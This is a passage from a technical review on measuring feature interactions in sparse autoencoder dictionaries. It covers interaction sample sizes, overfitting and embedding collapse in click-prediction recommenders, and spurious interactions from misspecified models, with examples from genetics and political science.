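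Even with enough data, the same pair can have different effects in different prompts. "Never" and "fails" together make a review more positive in "never fails to impress" and more negative in "never fails to disappoint". If both kinds of sentence were equally common, the average interaction would be near zero and a count of strong interactions would include every sentence, but you couldn't tell from either number that the effect depends on a third word.

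Coefficient sizes are also hard to compare across prompts. When the model generates text, Kang and colleagues measure how likely it is to repeat its original answer, so the measured outcome is different for each prompt. A coefficient of 0.5 for one answer need not mean the same thing as 0.5 for another, and their sum has no clear interpretation.

A usable global list would need to use the same outcome throughout and give the number of co-activations for each pair, along with the average and spread of its interaction. The researcher could then test the list by using it to predict the interactions in new prompts before running the search on them.

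## Overfitting and collapsed embeddings

### Data per pair

The number of co-activations matters because an interaction estimated from two tokens can look the same as one estimated from two million. Suppose a dictionary has $m$ independent, equally common features, and $K$ of them are active on each of $N$ tokens. A given pair then co-activates about $N(K/m)^2$ times. The table uses $N$ = 500 million, as for most of the PolySAE dictionaries, and $K$ = 64.

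| Pair | Expected co-activations |
|---|---|
| Two of 16,384 features | 7,600 |
| Two of 1,048,576 features | 1.9 |
| Two features that are each active once in 100,000 tokens | 0.05 |

The first two figures are still roughly right as averages when features are not independent, because a token with 64 active features always contains 2,016 pairs. But if some features are much more common than others, few pairs are close to the average. Suppose a tenth of the 16,384 features account for 90 percent of all activations. Then two of these common features co-activate about 620,000 times, while two rare ones co-activate only about 94 times, and pairs of rare features make up 81 percent of all pairs.

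### Sixteen times the data

Interactions also need more data than main effects. Andrew Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives this for a balanced experiment. Half of $N$ people get a treatment, half of each group are women, and outcomes within each group have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The main effect is the difference between two averages over $N/2$ people, so its standard error is

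$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The interaction is the effect on women minus the effect on men. It involves four averages over $N/4$ people each, which gives

$$\sqrt{4\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The interaction therefore has twice the main effect's standard error. If it is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 16 times the data.

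A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10 percent chance of detecting such an interaction. If it finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Gelman (2023) compares several cases in a follow-up post. If the treatment effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other, the factor is 16. With effects of 10 and 30 it is 4, and with 0 and 40 it is 1. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* includes a table in which the necessary sample rises from 664 to 10,624 people as the interaction shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15 standard deviations.

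The case with effects of 0 and 40 resembles a logical AND, so one might expect conjunctions of features to need little extra data. But dictionary data are far from balanced. With $n_{11}$ tokens on which both features are active, $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ with only one, and $n_{00}$ with neither, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1{n_{11}}+\frac1{n_{10}}+\frac1{n_{01}}+\frac1{n_{00}}}\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_{11}}}$$

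With 16,384 equally common features, each feature is active on about 1.95 million of the 500 million tokens, but any two are active together on only 7,600. The standard error of an interaction is therefore about 16 times that of a main effect, instead of twice. It would take 256 times the data to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and 1,024 times to detect one half as large.

These figures apply when each interaction is estimated separately. Gelman notes that the rule does not generally hold for regularized estimates, and a low-rank model estimates a rare pair's weight mostly from data on other pairs.

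### A sudden drop in the second epoch

Rare variables are a well-known cause of overfitting in recommender models. Click-prediction models often get worse abruptly at the start of the second epoch (pass through the training data), whereas neural networks for images usually train for many epochs and overfit gradually.

In *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on about 10 million cases from one day of Alibaba's display advertising and tested it on cases from the next day. The test AUC rose during the first epoch and fell sharply when the second began. They call this the one-epoch phenomenon, and it also occurred with public data from Amazon and Taobao.

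Zhang and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time. Network size, batch size and activation function made no clear difference. Even embeddings of length 1 did not prevent the drop. Neither did weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. A very low learning rate made the drop less obvious but gave a worse model. Logistic regression, which gives each variable a single weight, overfitted slightly but without a sudden drop.

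Rare variables had a much clearer effect. In these data, each value of the gender field occurred 3.4 million times on average, but each advertised item occurred only 11 times. The rarer half of all values made up 2.5 percent of occurrences. When Zhang and colleagues removed the two fields that contained item numbers, the drop disappeared. However, this model was worse than one trained for a single epoch on all fields, so the rare variables were useful as well as harmful.

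Zhang and colleagues also traced the problem to how the network uses the embeddings. When they continued training only the network after the first epoch, the drop occurred, but continuing to train only the embeddings largely avoided it.

### Labels stored in embeddings

Lettich and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond One Epoch*, explain this with a model small enough to solve exactly. Suppose each item has a true appeal with variance $\tau^2$, and each label is that appeal plus noise with variance $\nu^2$. The item's embedding is a single number, the average of the $n$ labels seen for it. The network multiplies the embedding by a weight $w$ to make its prediction. The best weights for a new case and for a repeated training case are

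$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\nu^2/n},\qquad w_{\text{repeated}}=1$$

The best weight for a repeated case is larger because the embedding already contains that case's own label. For an item seen once, the embedding is its one label, so a weight of 1 predicts that label perfectly. If $\tau^2=\nu^2=1$, the best weight for a new case is 0.5, and using 1 instead adds 0.5 to the expected squared error. For an item seen 100 times, the best weight for a new case is 0.99, and using 1 adds 0.0001.

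In the first epoch, the model predicts each case before its label has influenced the embeddings, so training discourages the network from relying on unreliable embeddings. By the second epoch, the label has already influenced the embeddings, so training rewards the network for relying on them even when they are unreliable.

Lettich and Gupta produced the same failure within the first epoch. For every batch, they updated the embeddings first, then scored the same cases again to update the network. On the three datasets, validation loss was 1.9 to 13.1 percent higher than with ordinary training, and predictions became 54 to 474 percent more sensitive to the embeddings. When they reversed the order, validation loss changed by less than half a percent. This is good evidence that stored labels can cause the overfitting. They acknowledge that it doesn't show how much of the usual second-epoch drop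 is due to stored labels.

### Remedies for repeated training

The simplest remedy is to remove rare variables. *Mitigating Early Training Collapse in CTR Models* (Biçici and Çetinyamaç, 2026) removed them from Huawei's advertising data, which extended useful training from two epochs to three or four and raised the AUC by 0.33 percent, compared with 0.15 percent from a lower learning rate. But removal can discard useful information. In *OCP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a stricter threshold for including items reduced the AUC for clicks at the retailer JD.com from 0.7764 to 0.7701.

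*Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the rare variables but resets all embeddings to random values at the start of each epoch. The rest of the network keeps its weights and learns from new embeddings that hold no information about the labels from earlier epochs. Two epochs with this method, called MEDA, beat one ordinary epoch for all five models on both datasets. For a plain network on the Taobao data, the AUC rose from 0.871 to 0.903. *Multi-Epoch learning with Data Augmentation for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) extends the method to models that keep training as new data arrive.

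Random resets also discard what the embeddings have learned. *EST* (2026) instead resets them to values from an existing production model, and reports that training for several epochs this way improved ranking within each user's results by 0.44 percent. *LazFormer* (2026) resets them to pre-trained values.

Li and Lyu (2025), in *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*, return to weight decay but make it stronger for rare variables. Their method, AdamAR, shrinks an embedding more the longer it has gone without an update. Over four epochs on the Avazu ad data, a plain network's AUC fell from 0.746 to 0.688 with ordinary training but stayed between 0.762 and 0.763 with AdamAR. AdamAR was already ahead in the first epoch, so overfitting to rare variables can begin before training cases repeat.

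Ordinary weight decay also prevented the drop on Avazu in these experiments, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. Li and Lyu applied it only to the embeddings and tried a wide range of strengths, which may explain the difference. On their Amazon data, weight decay helped for two epochs, and then the AUC fell.

Lettich and Gupta leave the embeddings alone and penalize the network for relying on uncertain ones. For each embedding, the penalty is the squared sensitivity of the prediction to that embedding times an estimate of its uncertainty. Their comparison gives the following AUCs:

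| Training | Amazon | MovieLens | Avazu |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary epoch | 0.852 | 0.677 | 0.741 |
| Four ordinary epochs | 0.823 | 0.510 | 0.684 |
| Four epochs, dropout on embeddings | 0.842 | 0.636 | 0.695 |
| Four epochs, MEDA | 0.865 | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Four epochs, AdamAR | 0.866 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| Four epochs, uncertainty penalty | 0.875 | 0.682 | 0.755 |

The uncertainty penalty did best on all three datasets, but on MovieLens its AUC peaked at 0.695 after two epochs. A version that treated all embeddings as equally uncertain did clearly worse on Amazon and Avazu, but just as well on MovieLens after four epochs.

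The size of the drop also depends on what the model predicts. *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training in Pinterest Ads* (2025) found that the total loss rose by 0.13 percent at the start of the second epoch, while the loss for predicting whether someone who clicked would add the product to their cart rose by 1.19 percent. A learning rate that depended on each value's frequency reduced the 1.19 percent rise to 0.23 percent.

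### How embeddings collapse

Longer embeddings, which should allow a recommender to learn more patterns, often bring little or no improvement because the learned vectors use only a few of the available dimensions (Guo, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *On the Embedding Collapse When Scaling Up Recommendation Models*).

They measured this with singular values, which describe how far the vectors in a table extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their measure, information abundance, is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest. Values of 4, 4, 4 and 4 give an information abundance of 4, the maximum for four dimensions. Values of 4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 give 1.3, so the vectors lie almost on a line.

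The explanation follows from how a factorization machine learns. An update to a user's vector adds or subtracts the vectors of the variables that occur with it. If those vectors lie close to a line, the updates do too. For the embedding $e_1$ of one variable, Guo and colleagues write the gradient as

$$\sum_i\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,\sigma_{i,k}\,v_{i,k}$$

where $i$ runs over the other fields, $v_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th direction of field $i$'s embeddings, $\sigma_{i,k}$ is the corresponding singular value, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ depends on the data and the prediction errors. Directions with large singular values get larger updates. A field with three values has at most three directions, so its interactions can push an item's vector in only three directions, however long the vector is. The item's vector then has the same effect on the embeddings of other fields.

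Guo and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three fields. They trained the embeddings of one field and kept the others fixed. The trained embeddings collapsed when one of the fixed fields had fewer values than the embeddings had dimensions.

A collapsed table is not necessarily a fault. If users differ in only five ways that matter for clicks, five dimensions are enough. A model that avoids collapse and predicts better would be stronger evidence that collapse loses useful information.

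### Why removing the interactions does not help

Guo and colleagues tried to reduce the collapse in DCN-V2, the network with cross layers, by weakening its interactions. They added a penalty that kept its projection matrices close to a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the relative sizes of the singular values. Information abundance rose, but larger models did not predict better. Their training loss kept falling while the validation AUC dropped, which is ordinary overfitting.

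Guo and colleagues also tested a plain neural network, which takes the embeddings as input without multiplying them together. Its embeddings collapsed less than DCN-V2's, but its AUC fell as the embeddings grew longer. They conclude that product terms usefully restrict the model, because without them it uses the extra dimensions to fit noise.

Their own remedy, multi-embedding, gives each variable several separate embeddings. Each set of embeddings has its own interaction layer, and the model averages the outputs of these layers. There must be a nonlinear step before the average. For an ordinary factorization machine without one, the sum over $M$ sets is

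$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\langle v_i^{(m)},v_j^{(m)}\rangle$$

which is just the inner product of two embeddings that are $M$ times as long.

The table shows test AUCs for three of the six models, at their original size and at ten times that size. xDeepFM combines product terms with an ordinary network.

| Model and dataset | Original | 10×, longer embeddings | 10×, multi-embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, Criteo | 0.8123 | 0.8114 | 0.8129 |
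| xDeepFM, Criteo | 0.8122 | 0.8112 | 0.8130 |
| DCN-V2, Criteo | 0.8134 | 0.8136 | 0.8139 |
| Plain network, Avazu | 0.7874 | 0.7865 | 0.7888 |
| xDeepFM, Avazu | 0.7874 | 0.7869 | 0.7893 |
| DCN-V2, Avazu | 0.7879 | 0.7886 | 0.7894 |

The improvement is consistent but small. Recommender researchers often consider an AUC difference of 0.001 meaningful. By that standard, the largest multi-embedding version improved on the original for five of the six models on Avazu but only one on Criteo. Tencent nevertheless adopted the method for its advertising and reported a 3.9 percent increase in the value of sales from one placement. The sets of embeddings became more similar when they shared one interaction layer, and larger models then improved less.

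Training on more data did not reliably prevent collapse. With embeddings of length 40, average information abundance was 13.3 when Guo and colleagues trained on 1 percent of the Criteo data and 6.6 when they used all of it. They take this as evidence that interactions, rather than a shortage of data, cause most of the collapse. But training on little data also leaves embeddings closer to their random starting values, which are spread over all dimensions, so high information abundance can mean that a model has learned little.

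### Scaling results from 2025 and 2026

Recommender companies have since shifted from enlarging embedding tables to enlarging the layers that combine embeddings. *Compress, Cross and Scale* (2026) cites HSTU, a recommender with over a trillion parameters whose quality improves steadily with more computation. *Understanding Embedding Scaling in Collaborative Filtering* (2025) cites an earlier result that adding parameters has less effect than adding data.

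Collapse still occurs in newer designs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expand More, Shrink Less*, studied RankMixer, which groups embeddings into vectors and alternates between mixing parts of them and passing each vector through its own small network. They measured effective rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The mixing steps increased it, but the small networks decreased it again. On Criteo, the final layer had only a slightly higher effective rank than the original embeddings. A redesigned version increased the effective rank and beat the best existing model by more than 0.001 in AUC.

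*Understanding DNNs in Feature Interaction Models* (2026) found that an ordinary nonlinear network placed beside or after the interaction layer reduces embedding collapse. This is compatible with the RankMixer result, which concerns the outputs of later layers. Such networks may therefore help recommenders by preserving more varied embeddings rather than by finding high-order interactions that the product terms miss.

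Sun and colleagues at JD.com required the matrix that projects the item embeddings to have orthonormal columns. Unlike the penalty in DCN-V2, this improved predictions. In a model with 700 million parameters, it raised the share of cases with a correct first-level prediction from 23.42 to 23.94 percent. The constraint also applies to a different part of the model than the DCN-V2 penalty does, and it leaves the later interaction layers free.

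It is less clear that the gain came from preventing collapse. Sun and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how evenly the singular values were distributed, and the score rose only from 0.973 to 0.979, so the original embeddings were already spread over most of their dimensions. In a live test, order volume rose by 13.1 percent, but the new system also had over five times as many items in its vocabulary and a different architecture.

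### High-order interactions and overfitting

Higher orders make the shortage of data worse. In a balanced experiment, an interaction of order $k$ compares $2^k$ averages over $N/2^k$ cases each, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{2^k\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2^k}}=\frac{2^k\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

Each additional order of interaction doubles the standard error. If each order also halves the effect size, a third-order interaction needs 256 times as much data as a main effect. Dictionary data are again less favorable, because with 16,384 equally common features and 500 million tokens, a triple co-activates only about 30 times.

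Research on neural networks links high-order interactions to overfitting more directly. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study interactions between parts of a network's input, such as words or image regions. They describe two phases of training. The network first loses most of the medium- and high-order interactions that came from its random starting weights. It then learns interactions of gradually increasing order, and moves from underfitting to overfitting as it does so. In related experiments, the same group found that high-order interactions generalize less well to new data than low-order ones.

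This agrees with the standard errors above, but a high-order interaction can still be real. A network that recognizes a five-word idiom may need a fifth-order interaction, and the idiom can be common enough to learn reliably. High order is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence that an interaction is real.

### What carries over to dictionaries

An SAE is less likely to overfit than a model that predicts clicks. A click is a single yes or no that depends partly on chance, while an activation vector has hundreds of entries and is fully determined by the text and the model. Researchers can also generate more activations by running the model on more text, so they rarely need a second epoch. And an SAE computes its code from the vector it has to reconstruct, on new tokens as well as old ones, so the code itself doesn't create the difference between new and repeated cases that causes errors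 in a recommender.

Interaction terms can still store individual training tokens in their parameters. Suppose a decoder has a separate direction for each pair, and one pair has no real interaction. If that pair has co-activated $n$ times in training with strengths of 1, the best-fitting direction is the average of the $n$ reconstruction errors on those tokens. If these errors are unrelated to each other and have an average squared length of $s$, the extra term lowers the training error by $s/n$ per token and raises the expected error on new tokens by the same amount. For $n=1$, the training error falls to zero and the expected error on a new token doubles. For $n=7{,}600$, both changes are about 0.013 percent of $s$.

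This is negligible for one pair, but every token has 2,016 pairs. With a direction for each of the 134 million pairs, the additional error on new tokens would be roughly 27 percent. A dictionary with a million features would have more pairs than training tokens and could fit its training data almost perfectly without finding any real interactions.

PolySAE has only 98,306 interaction parameters for 500 million vectors, so it has little capacity to memorize tokens. It is weaker on rare pairs, where it can extrapolate wrongly without producing a gap between average training and test error. A sparse list of pairs avoids this problem only if each pair has enough co-activations of its own.

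Collecting more text helps with moderately rare pairs but soon becomes impractical for rarer ones. If two independent features are each active once in 100,000 tokens, observing 20 co-activations would take about 200 billion tokens. Researchers would instead have to find or write texts likely to contain both concepts.

The mechanism behind embedding collapse could also affect dictionaries. In a decoder with product terms, the update to one feature's embedding depends on the embeddings of the features active with it. If a few common features dominate, the embeddings of rarer features may end up in the same few directions. PolySAE's orthonormal projection prevents its embedding table from losing rank, but the interaction terms may still use the available dimensions unevenly. PolySAE did not benefit from higher interaction ranks, which resembles the recommender results. This is only weak evidence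 of collapse, because training also missed better solutions at lower ranks.

### Checks for overfitting and collapse

Average test error is a poor check because rare pairs barely affect it. A better check is to group pairs by how often they co-activated in training (0, 1–9, 10–99, and so on), then compare reconstruction error with and without each pair's term on held-out tokens where the pair is active. If the term helps for pairs with thousands of co-activations but not for pairs with fewer than ten, researchers should not interpret the weights of the rarer pairs. The group with no co-activations is especially useful for PolySAE because it directly tests the low-rank extrapolation.

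The comparison needs a baseline, like the random-pair control for AutoFIS. The researcher could replace each pair's direction with the direction of another pair of similar strength. If an interaction is real, its own direction should reduce the error more than the replacement does.

Another check is to fit the interaction terms once on each half of the text, keeping the encoder and the linear part of the decoder fixed. The cosine similarity between the two directions fitted for a pair shows how reproducible its interaction is. Plotting this similarity against the pair's number of co-activations would show how many are needed for a reproducible fit. The two fits can agree and still be wrong, because a low-rank model can make the same wrong extrapolation from both halves.

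In PolySAE, two measurements would help detect collapse: the singular values of $C^{(2)}$, which show how many output directions the quadratic interactions use, and the spread of the first 64 entries of $p$ over real tokens. The singular values of the embedding matrix $U$ can't be used to detect it, because $U$ has orthonormal columns and so its singular values all equal 1.

Each of the 64 interaction columns of $U$ has length 1, so their squared entries add up to 64 over the whole dictionary, or about 0.004 per feature on average. Plotting each feature's share (the sum of squares in its row) against its frequency would show whether common features take up most of this total. If they do, the model has little capacity left for interactions between rare features, and a near-zero weight for such a pair would not be evidence that the features don't interact.

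## Spurious interactions from misspecified models

A model that leaves something out can produce a false interaction. Unlike overfitting, this problem does not shrink as the data grow, and more data only make the wrong estimate more precise. Splitting the data in half does not reveal the error, since both halves contain it. Testing on new cases often doesn't either, because the product term stands in for what the model left out and so improves the predictions.

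### Curvature

Suppose $y = x^2$, and a second variable $z$ has no effect on $y$ but has a correlation of $r = 0.5$ with $x$. Both have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher who does not know about the curve fits the usual model with $x$, $z$ and $xz$. The product is uncorrelated with $x$ and $z$ themselves here, so its weight is simply its covariance with $y$ divided by its variance:

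$$\beta_3=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(xz,\,x^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(xz)}=\frac{2r}{1+r^2}=\frac{1}{1.25}=0.8$$

In this model, both main effects are zero, and one more unit of $x$ raises $y$ by 0.8 when $z = 1$ and lowers it by 0.8 when $z = -1$. The true effect of $x$ is $2x$, whatever $z$ is. The false interaction accounts for 40 percent of the variation in $y$.

This happens because $z$ tends to be high when $x$ is high, so $xz$ resembles $x^2$. If the researcher adds $x^2$ to the model, it gets a weight of 1 and the product's weight drops to zero. Adding only $z^2$ makes the error worse, raising the product's weight from 0.8 to 1.0. So a researcher who doesn't know which variable has the curved effect should add both squares.

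Even a slight curve can produce a spurious interaction if there are many cases. Suppose $x^2$ accounts for 1 percent of the variation in $y$ and the rest is noise. The product term then accounts for 0.4 percent, and with 2,000 cases the interaction would be significant at the 5 percent level about 80 percent of the time. With the hundreds of millions of tokens used to train a dictionary, it would be significant practically always. Uri Simonsohn reports in *Interacting With Curves* (2024) that the false-positive rate can reach 100 percent in realistic situations, and that the estimated effects can reliably have the wrong sign.

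Simonsohn (2025), in *Dear Political Scientists*, gives a more concrete example. An admissions committee rates PhD applicants by the logarithm of their score on the GRE, an entrance exam, and ignores everything else. Applicants with high scores also tend to have more research experience. A regression of the ratings on score, experience and their product gives a significant negative interaction, as if the committee cared less about the exam when applicants had experience. In a second version, the committee uses the same rule, but foreign applicants with high scores tend to have less experience, and the false interaction becomes positive.

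If $x$ and $z$ are independent, the formula gives zero. Random assignment of $x$ therefore protects against this error, but features are not randomly assigned to tokens in ordinary text.

### The scale of the outcome

Two effects that add exactly on one scale will usually not add on another. Suppose two features each raise the log-odds of the next word by 2, starting from −4. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the word comes next divided by the probability that it does not.)

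| Scale | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.28 |
| Log probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.46 |

The same four predictions have no interaction, a positive one or a negative one, depending on the scale. The interaction in probabilities also depends on the starting log-odds. It is exactly zero if they start at −2 and −0.28 if they start at 0.

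Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) illustrate the problem using travel times. Driving 50 km/h instead of 40 shortens a trip by 30 minutes, but driving 70 instead of 60 shortens the same trip by only about 14. The increase in speed is the same in both cases, so there is no interaction in speed, which means there must be one in travel time.

The "latte" interaction also depends on the scale. It is 4.5 in the invented scores, 0.41 if we take their natural logarithms, and −0.19 if we replace each score $s$ with $-1/s$. Some scale between the logarithm and $-1/s$ makes it exactly zero. A scale that removes the interaction exists for any two-by-two table in which each feature changes the outcome in the same direction with and without the other.

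Other interactions remain on every scale that preserves the order of the outcomes. One example is a reversal, as with "never" and "fails", which each make a review more negative but together can make it more positive. Another is a pure conjunction with outcomes 0, 0, 0 and 4, because no such scale can make the step from 0 to 4 as small as the step from 0 to 0. Such interactions are the safer findings for an interpretability researcher with no strong reason to prefer one scale.

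### Gene interactions explained by a third variant

A missing main effect can also produce a false interaction, as a well-known case from genetics shows. In *Detection and replication of epistasis influencing transcription in humans* (2014), Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues searched for epistasis, in which pairs of common genetic variants interact to affect how active a gene is. Using data on the activity of 7,339 genes in the blood of 846 people, they found 501 interactions affecting 238 genes, with a significance threshold of $2.91\times10^{-16}$. In two other datasets, 30 of the interactions were again significant at a conservative threshold.

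This was much stricter than most searches for interactions. Later that year, Wood, Tuke and colleagues (2014), in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, replicated many of the interactions, but found that in each case a single third variant could explain all of the apparent epistasis. They had complete genome sequences for 450 people, whereas the original study had measured only some of the variants.

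In an invented example, variants $x$ and $z$ have no effect, and an unmeasured variant $u$ raises a gene's activity by 5 regardless of the person's other variants.

| | Neither | $x$ only | $z$ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who carry $u$ | 2% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Average contribution of $u$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The contrast is 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. In general, if $u$ adds $\beta_u$ to the outcome, the false interaction is

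$$\beta_u\,\big[P(u\mid x,z)-P(u\mid x\text{ only})-P(u\mid z\text{ only})+P(u\mid\text{neither})\big]$$

The spurious interaction vanishes only if the frequency of $u$ is itself additive in $x$ and $z$. Parents tend to pass on neighboring variants together, so a combination of two measured variants often marks a stretch of chromosome that also carries a third. *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)* attributes the effect to imperfect correlations among all three variants. If $x$ matched $u$ perfectly, the main effect of $x$ would capture the entire effect of $u$, and the product term would explain nothing more. Replicating the interaction in a new population does not rule out this problem if that population has the same pattern of inheritance.

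Hemani and colleagues replied that this could not explain pairs in which one variant is near the gene and the other far from it, because variants that far apart are not correlated in this way. They kept investigating and retracted the paper in August 2021. In *Retraction Note*, Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues (2021) explain that the standard test for interactions can produce too many false positives when the measured variants only partly track a nearby variant with a large effect, and that they no longer knew whether their interactions came from biology or from the test.

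All 14 authors accepted the new interpretation, but one, Greg Gibson, opposed the retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021), Gibson argued that retracting the paper could discourage scientists from correcting themselves. The senior author, Joseph Powell, told the site that the group had first submitted a warning about the test in October 2015. The simulations needed to understand the problem involved hundreds of billions of tests.

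Unequal noise can make a test fail in this way. Suppose 10 percent of people carry $x$, half of all people carry an unrelated variant $z$, and the outcome has a variance of 4 among carriers of $x$ and 1 among everyone else. Such a difference arises if only some carriers of $x$ also carry a strong unmeasured variant. The standard test assumes a single variance for everyone, about 1.3 here. But the interaction estimate depends mainly on the small, noisy group, so its true standard error is 1.7 times the assumed one. A test at the 5 percent level would give a false alarm about 25 percent of the time. At the 0.1 percent level, the rate would be 5 percent, or 50 times too high, so stricter thresholds make the relative error larger. Standard errors that allow for unequal variances solve this particular problem.

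*Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping* used sequence data to recheck 131 replicated interactions, adjusting for each known variant that affected the gene, one at a time. Of these interactions, 57 remained significant. Some of the 57 may still be false, because the analysis did not adjust for several variants together and the data measured rare variants less accurately. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* calls the problem unsolved, because adjusting for all observed main effects does not guarantee that every main effect has been included.

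### Published interactions in political science

Social scientists usually estimate interactions with a single product term, which assumes that the effect of $x$ changes by the same amount with each one-unit increase in $z$. In 2019, the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Jonathan Mummolo and Yiqing Xu checked this assumption for 46 interactions that 22 articles in five leading journals had claimed to find.

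Their main tool, the binning estimator, divides the cases into three equal groups with low, medium and high $z$. It fits a separate line in each group and estimates the effect of $x$ at the group's median $z$. They used it to test whether the effect differed between the low and high groups and whether it changed at a constant rate. They also checked whether $z$ had extreme values on which the result might depend. Of the 41 interactions with enough data for all three checks, 4 passed all three, 12 failed one, 18 failed two and 7 failed all three.

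In roughly 70 percent of cases, the effects in the low and high groups did not differ significantly. This does not show that 70 percent of the interactions were false, because comparing groups has less statistical power than fitting one line to all the data, and interactions are hard to detect even with the more powerful method.

Some of the individual cases are more convincing. One article reported that publicity about Vietnamese legislators' performance reduced their participation in provinces with high internet use. The interaction disappeared when Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu removed four extreme observations, less than 0.9 percent of the data. Another article studied whether the effect of UN Security Council authorizations on American public opinion depended on how similar the council's preferences were to those of the United States. All the authorizations occurred at nearly the same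 level of similarity, so the data contained no information about their effect at other levels. The reported interaction came from extending a straight line to those levels.

### The dispute over binning

The binning estimator allows the interaction to take any shape across the three groups, but within each group it assumes the effect of $x$ is linear, so it leaves out $x^2$ just as the ordinary regression does. In the admissions example, applicants in the high-experience group also have higher exam scores (676 on average, compared with 413 in the low group), and an extra point raises the logarithm less at a higher score. The binning estimator's estimate of the exam's effect therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.18. In a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn tried the method on 300 simulated scenarios with curved effects and no interaction, and in several its false-positive rate exceeded 70 percent.

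Simonsohn recommends generalized additive models (GAMs), which fit a smooth curve for each variable and a separate smooth surface for the interaction. They performed very well in the 300 scenarios, but those scenarios included only the two variables of interest.

In *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)*, Hainmueller, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that critics judge their method against the wrong quantity. They want to estimate the average effect of $x$ among cases with a given $z$. For $y = x^2$, the effect of $x$ is $2x$, and cases with a given $z$ have an average $x$ of $0.5z$, so the average effect is $z$. It therefore rises by 1.0 per unit of $z$, which matches the coefficient on the product when the regression included only $z^2$. They grant that their more flexible kernel estimator needs a lot of data to recover this quantity when the effect of $x$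 is curved.

Simonsohn replies that comparing cases with low and high $z$ while $x$ also changes breaks the usual rule of holding everything else constant. With $x$ held constant, the effect does not depend on $z$. Serrano-Serrat (2026) defines the comparisons with and without $x$ held constant as separate quantities and notes that they diverge when effects are nonlinear and the treatment's distribution differs between groups.

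Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. A researcher needs the average effect on a certain kind of text to know how much suppressing a feature would change the model's output on such text. Finding out whether the model combines two features requires holding their strengths constant, and for that purpose Simonsohn's criticism is right. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that neither the average effect nor its change with $z$ shows that $z$ causes the change. Showing that would require $z$ to vary as if at random.

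They also object that GAMs become unreliable with many other variables, because the researcher has to know in advance which relationships are nonlinear. They recommend methods such as double machine learning, which *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) develops further. In the simplest form of double machine learning, flexible models first predict $x$ and $y$ from all the other variables, and the effect estimate then uses only the parts of $x$ and $y$ that those predictions don't explain. The objection to GAMs matters for dictionaries because every token has dozens of other active features.

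### Interactions among the control variables

Omitting a different interaction can also bias the one of interest. Take the earlier question of whether schooling raises women's wages as much as men's. Suppose schooling $x$ has the same effect for both, but a test score $w$ is worth more to one group. Let $x$ and $w$ have a correlation of 0.5, code gender $z$ as 1 or −1 in equal numbers and independent of both, and scale $x$ and $w$ to mean 0 and variance 1. If the part of wages that interests us is $y = zw$, a regression without $zw$ gives the schooling–gender product a weight of

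$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(xz,\,zw)}{\mathrm{Var}(xz)}=\mathrm{Cov}(x,w)=0.5$$

Including the test score as an ordinary control variable does not change this. Only its product with gender does.

This error is common in economics. *Omitted Variable Bias in Interacted Models*, by Feigenberg, Ost and Qureshi, re-examined 205 estimates from 17 papers in the *American Economic Review*. The omission mattered in about 60 percent of the papers, even though the researchers had the missing variables in their own data.

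The obvious remedy is to add the product of $z$ with every control variable, but Blackwell and Olson warn in *Reducing Model Misspecification and Bias in the Estimation of Interactions* (2022) that this can overfit and make the estimates unstable. They instead adapt a method called post-double-selection. It runs separate lassos on the outcome, $x$ and $xz$, then fits an ordinary regression with every control term that any of the three selected. The extra lassos are necessary because a lasso on the outcome alone may drop a term that predicts the outcome only weakly but is closely correlated with $xz$, which would leave most of the bias in place.

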